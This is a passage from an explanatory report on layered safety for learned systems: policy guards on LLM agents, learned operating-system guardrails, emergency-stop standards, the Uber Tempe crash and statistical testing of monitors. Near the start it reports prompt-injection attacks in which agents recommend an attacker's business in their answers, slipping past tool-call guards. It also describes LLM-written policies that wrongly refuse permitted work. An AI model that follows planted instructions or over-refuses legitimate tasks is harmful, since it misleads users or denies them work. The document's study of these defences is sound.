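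Checks on tool calls cannot control what an agent writes to its user. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports 69 attacks counted as successful in 4,745 runs under an information-flow policy. In 23 of these attacks, the system had denied the harmful calls. In the other 46, the agent recommended the attacker's business in its final answer, which involves no tool call.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) tested rules on customer-service tasks without an attacker. Unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, while the guard let none through. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, a difference that could be chance. When the guard refused without explanation, success fell to 68.9%. An explanation helps the agent find a permitted way to finish.

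All these systems work best with narrow tools. A rule can easily check a payment's recipient and amount, but working out what a page of program code will do is much harder. For their Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues therefore switched off the tool that runs arbitrary Python code.

### Guardrails inside an operating system

A computer's operating system makes thousands of small decisions a second, such as which program to run next or which disk to read from. Machine-learned components can make some of these decisions better than hand-written rules can, but they sometimes fail badly. One wrong decision usually does little harm, so a limit can be based on the overall results instead of a check of every action.

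Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose guardrails that pair a measurable property with a corrective action. They list six kinds of property:

| Property | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | The range of the inputs still matches the training data |
| Stable decisions | Slightly different measurements don't cause very different decisions |
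| Legal outputs | The model allocates no more memory than is available |
| Good decisions | A learned cache does better than choosing at random |
| Low overhead | Running the model costs less time than it saves |
| Fairness and progress | No program that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds |

When a property fails, the system can record the failure, replace the model with a conventional rule, retrain the model, or lower the priority of other programs or stop them. Recording is enough when the inputs drift slowly. If the model produces illegal outputs, the system should immediately replace it with the conventional rule, which most operating systems still contain. This is an advantage over many robots, which have no tested backup for their task.

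One example uses LinnOS, a learned component that predicts whether a disk will respond slowly, so that the system can read from another copy of the data. If the model wrongly predicts a fast response, the request goes to a slow disk. A guardrail checks once a second whether such mistakes exceed 5%, and switches the model off if they do. In the reported run, the average delay fell after the guardrail switched the model off.

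A check once a second suits slow disks, where harm builds up gradually, but would come too late to stop a bank transfer. The evidence is also limited to this one demonstration. The example has no rule for switching the model back on. Saxena and colleagues also warn that several guardrails together could make the system oscillate, with each correction breaking another property.

### Who writes the policy

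The developers of an operating system can write a few guardrails by hand because its purpose hardly changes. A company can do the same for an agent with one job, such as changing airline bookings. But a general-purpose assistant gets a new task with every request, and nobody will write a policy by hand each time. A language model can write the policy instead, but then a learned component both sets the limit and acts within it.

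Models that turn policies into rules make mistakes that a person would probably notice at once. When Yu and colleagues had a model do this with a retailer's policy, "authenticate the user first" became a ban on every tool until the user was authenticated. The ban included the two tools that authenticate users, so no user could have been authenticated. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for the retailer. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A more powerful model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

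Other rules work but don't match the instruction they came from. The model turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. This test needs records of similar work, which don't exist for an unfamiliar task.

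Sapien's policy-writing model faces that problem with each new request. The model is kept away from untrusted files, which protects it from planted instructions but forces it to predict what the agent will find. In one case, its policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", while the database listed "London Luxury". On the longer tasks, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one retry, usually by taking another permitted route. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to a permitted one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of those refusals blocked the one change the task required, so the agent had no other route.

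A vague request causes the opposite error, a policy that permits too much. If the user writes "handle my inbox", almost any action could be appropriate, so Sapien's policy permits nearly all of them. Tiffany and colleagues suggest detecting such requests and asking the user to clarify them before the agent starts.

For an unfamiliar task, a policy that is too narrow usually does less harm than one that is too broad. If a narrow policy wrongly blocks the payment to Acme, the user can pay the invoice by hand, while a payment to a thief may be impossible to recover. But frequent refusals would tempt users to approve every exception without reading it. The assistant could instead start with read-only access, show the user the supplier, account number and amount it has found, and ask permission to make that one payment.

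## Combining context limits with emergency stops and testing

Context limits act before anything has gone wrong. Developers combine them with testing before use, which measures how often each part of the system fails, and with emergency stops, which halt the system once somebody has noticed danger.

Suppose the developers of the delivery robot test it in daylight on dry and wet pavements. They learn how well it copes in those conditions, and the daylight limit keeps it out of the dark, where they have no results. Neither measure helps if the robot heads for an open manhole at noon, because nobody tested that hazard and the limit permits driving then. An attendant can still press the stop button, but only if they see the manhole in time.

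### What machinery standards require

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets requirements for emergency stops on almost all machines. A single human action must trigger the stop, so automatic braking does not count as an emergency stop even when it does the same job. The stop must work at all times and override every other function, without disabling protection such as fire suppression. The person pressing the button should not have to think about the consequences first.

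For a machine with a learned controller, the override requirement implies that the stop command should reach the brakes or motors without passing through that controller. The stop also stays in force until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. Such a stop would have held the Cruise robotaxi in place after it hit the pedestrian in San Francisco.

An emergency stop is either category 0, which cuts the power immediately, or category 1, which brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. Designers choose between them by assessing the risks. For example, a robot on a slope could roll away after a category 0 stop unless its brakes engage when it loses power.

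Under the standard, designers may not use an emergency stop in place of other safeguards. An earlier edition, ISO (1996), already described the emergency stop as a backup measure. The robot's developers therefore could not leave out the daylight limit just because the attendant has an emergency stop button.

### When a stop fails

An emergency stop fails if nobody notices the danger early enough. For every second of delay, a delivery robot at 6 km/h travels 1.7 m and a car at 45 mph travels 20 m. The robot then needs about 40 cm to brake, and the car needs at least 22 m.

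Even an attentive person can react too late, because a car that has failed to recognise an obstacle looks just like one that is about to brake for it. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², must start braking about 67 m before the obstacle. If it does not, the driver can still stop in time by braking at 9 m/s² from at least 22 m away. The driver therefore has about 45 m, or just over two seconds, to realise that the car will not brake and to press the pedal.

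Some machines have no safe stopped state. A drone falls if its rotors stop, and an aeroplane must keep moving to stay in the air. ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce risk. An aircraft instead needs a command to hover, climb or land, which only a working controller can carry out. The aircraft's minimal risk condition is usually to be on the ground, which may take minutes to reach.

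### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

| Time before impact | What the software took the woman for | What it did |
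|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Nothing |
| 5.2 s | An unknown, stationary object | Nothing |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either stationary or moving along the next lane | Nothing |
| 2.6 s | A bicycle, first stationary and then moving along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 s | An unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
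| 1.2 s | A bicycle in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

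The car was within all its operating limits. Uber allowed automated driving in Tempe at up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain, in snow or on roads where snow had accumulated. The software prevented anyone from switching on the automation away from a mapped route, while the operator was responsible for following the weather rules. The car was on the route, on a dry road, travelling at just under 45 mph. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

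Uber suppressed emergency braking for one second because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not warn the operator. If the car could still avoid a collision after the delay, it would brake as hard as its settings allowed. If it could not, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, without any attempt to lessen the impact.

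A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much these settings mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the woman. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 m if full braking began instantly. Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g, which requires about 27 m, and had limited how quickly the braking could build up. Even without the one-second delay, the car would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph under those limits, instead of 39 mph.

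The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could brake for pedestrians, but Uber's modifications switched it off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably a best case.

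The last safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from its test cars. Its supervisors rarely reviewed the video of operators. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

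Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 with two people in each car and a camera system that warned an inattentive driver. The Volvo system stayed on, and Uber's software could now brake without delay, even if only to soften an impact. Uber confined testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and cut the maximum speed to 25 mph, which reduces braking distance by about 70%. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at this speed after it removed the delay, but it did not establish whether that would hold at 45 mph.

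### Testing inside the limit

With a context limit, developers have to show that the learned model works in fewer conditions. Suppose the delivery robot could encounter three levels of light, four kinds of weather and three types of paving, which makes 36 combinations. If its operational design domain (ODD) allows only daylight and only dry or rainy weather, six combinations remain. At 300 trials for each combination, the developers need 1,800 trials instead of 10,800.

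The National Academies recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios and requiring lower error rates where an error would do more harm. Testing the robot might require far more images of road crossings than of empty pavements, even if it spends most of its time on empty pavements.

But the limit only replaces the other 9,000 trials if it works, so the developers also have to test the limiter. Testing a light meter is quick, but a camera model that recognises fog needs trials in many kinds of fog and on many streets, so the developers could end up avoiding far fewer than 9,000 trials overall.

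Developers can calculate how much a successful series of trials establishes. If a monitor misses a share p of ODD exits, the probability that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 trials produce no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%, as it was for the uncertainty wrapper's 300 images in light rain. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 series of 300 trials would have no misses. A single miss raises the number of trials needed to support the same limit by more than half.

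| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The trials must be independent. If the developers take 300 images on ten foggy mornings, and the fog detector either works all morning or fails all morning, they have only ten independent trials. Ten trials without a miss show only that the miss rate is below about 26%.

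The result also holds only for conditions like those in the sample. If 270 of the 300 trials took place in thick fog and 30 in thin mist, the 1% limit applies to that mixture. For mist alone, the limit is 9.5%. A robot that meets mostly mist could therefore have a miss rate much higher than 1%.

Uber's 50,000 trips along the Tempe route illustrate the same problem. If these had been identical, independent trials without a pedestrian collision, they would have put an upper limit on the risk of about one collision in 17,000 trips. But the number of trips does not show how often the software had to handle somebody crossing between junctions at night, which was the situation that mattered.

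The National Academies suggest choosing trials for the limiter by collecting examples that surround the permitted domain. For the daylight robot, these would include dusk, dawn, unlit underpasses and thick cloud. Testers can change image backgrounds to find out whether a detector relies on the wrong cue, for instance by putting fog in front of a summer street instead of an autumn one. They also have to run the limiter in permitted conditions, because one that always stops the robot would pass every test for missed exits from the domain.

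Finally, testers need to check the whole response. A fog detector may correctly raise its alarm, but the stop command may arrive too late or the robot may stop on a tram line. Testing the detector on stored images would not reveal either problem.

### When the layers fail together

Suppose a system leaves its permitted conditions once in 1,000 hours. Its monitor misses 10% of these ODD exits, and the emergency stop fails in half of them. If the failures are independent, the rate of exits that neither measure catches is

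1/1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1/20,000 per hour

If the stop fails every time the monitor does, the rate is

1/1,000 × 0.10 × 1 = 1/10,000 per hour

In the second case, the monitor still misses 10 of 100 exits and the stop still fails in 50. But the stop fails in all 10 of the exits that the monitor misses, compared with about five if the failures were independent. When both fail, whether an accident follows depends on luck.

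This also affects which improvements are worthwhile. If engineers reduce the stop's overall failure rate from 50% to 20%, the calculation that assumes independent failures gives one unprotected exit in 50,000 hours. But if the stop still fails whenever the monitor does, the rate remains one in 10,000 hours, because the stop has improved only in cases the monitor already handled.

Developers therefore need to know how often the stop works in the cases the monitor misses. With a 10% miss rate, they need about 300 exits to collect 30 such cases. Waiting for that many exits in ordinary use would take 300,000 hours, so they would have to stage most of them on a test track. They could then repeat each missed case with an attendant who does not know what is coming.

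Two layers can fail together even if they share no parts. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British safety consultancy Adelard, give an example with two cameras that each detect 85% of vehicles. They put the probability that both miss a vehicle at about 2% (0.15 × 0.15) and require evidence that the failures are independent.

Weather alone could break that assumption. Suppose each camera misses 10% of vehicles in clear weather and 60% in fog, and that a tenth of all vehicles appear in fog. Each camera still misses 15% overall. But even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, both miss

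0.9 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.60² = 0.045

or 4.5% of vehicles, twice the original estimate. In fog, both miss 36%. A limit that keeps the vehicle out of fog would reduce the figure to 1%, provided that the limiter does not depend on the same cameras.

People can depend on the automation in a similar way. In Tempe, the operator looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving, but she was probably more likely to miss this particular failure than that average suggests. The alarm that should have regained her attention relied on the same software that had failed to recognise the woman, and it sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The software's usual success had also given the operator less reason to watch the road. A designer who treated her as an independent safeguard might therefore underestimate the risk by assuming that she would miss only about a third of sudden hazards.

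### Joining the layers in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote templates for such arguments for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Each template breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly.

For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on permitted pavements in daylight. The smaller claims could be that

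- the model and its safety filter prevent collisions in daylight, based on road trials;
- the limiter stops the robot before it gets too dark, based on trials at dusk;
- the emergency stop halts the robot within 40 cm, based on brake tests.

Even if all these claims are true, the robot could still be unsafe, because the limiter and the stop might fail together. The templates therefore require a "side claim" that explains why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one, and evidence about dependence between the layers belongs in that side claim.

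Bloomfield and colleagues also have developers look for "defeaters", which are reasons to reject or doubt a claim. Several of the defeaters they list for monitors apply to the robot.

| Counterargument | How it could affect the robot | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor and the sensor it checks fail for the same reason | A dirty lens blinds both the pavement model and the light estimate | Use a separate light meter, or include the dependence in the calculation |
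| The monitor is too slow | The robot enters an underpass before the limiter responds | Simplify the check, and raise an alert when it falls behind |
| The monitor reacts too readily | The robot keeps stopping on crossings | Analyse false alarms and misses together for the whole system |
| The system cannot detect that it has left its permitted conditions | No sensor detects ice on the pavement | Define the condition more precisely, or restrict where and when the robot operates |
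| Tests leave out part of the permitted conditions | All the trials at dusk took place under street lamps | Run more trials, or narrow the claim |

Developers will not be able to resolve every doubt. The case should record those that remain, because a reader who sees only the claims cannot judge how strong the argument is. The templates allow developers to calculate overall confidence, but Bloomfield and colleagues call this a research topic and expect most developers to rely on judgement. Two reviewers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same case.

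The monitor template also mentions the people who have to take over when a monitor fails, but it leaves this important layer outside its scope. A case for Uber's test cars could have answered every technical objection in the list and still relied on an operator who was not watching the road. Developers who count a person as a safeguard need evidence about that person's attention and reaction time, just as they need test results for the brakes.

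Someone independent should also examine the case. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars when Uber was testing in Tempe. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before issuing a permit. It also wanted federal regulators to require safety self-assessments and evaluate them.

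### Revising the limits with field data

Ordinary use can disprove the estimates in a safety case. Suppose the robot's developers expected one ODD exit per 1,000 hours, but records from the first 5,000 hours contain 15. That is three times the expected number and very unlikely to be chance. With the same monitor and stop, the estimated rate of unprotected exits rises from one per 20,000 hours to about one per 6,700, or about one per 3,300 if the stop fails whenever the monitor does.

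The developers can tighten the limit immediately, for instance by ending deliveries half an hour before sunset. They should have to run new trials before widening it again, since a month without incidents may mean only that nothing difficult happened.

A log of alarms and button presses leaves out the times the system left its permitted operating context unnoticed. For the daylight limit, the developers could find these by later checking each trip against sunset times and readings from a separate light meter. Encounters with unfamiliar objects are harder to find this way, so somebody may have to review a random sample of the video.

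A correction can introduce new faults. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend assessing the effects of each change, repeating earlier tests and installing the update on a few vehicles first. During that time, developers must also check that old and new versions work safely alongside each other. If they retrain a model, they may have to reset the monitor's threshold. But delaying an update can be riskier than installing it if the current version has a serious flaw.

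Before the Tempe crash, Uber had some of the information it needed to set tighter limits. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. The company could have lowered its cars' speed limit at night, or kept them off roads where people often crossed, until its software could predict those people's paths.
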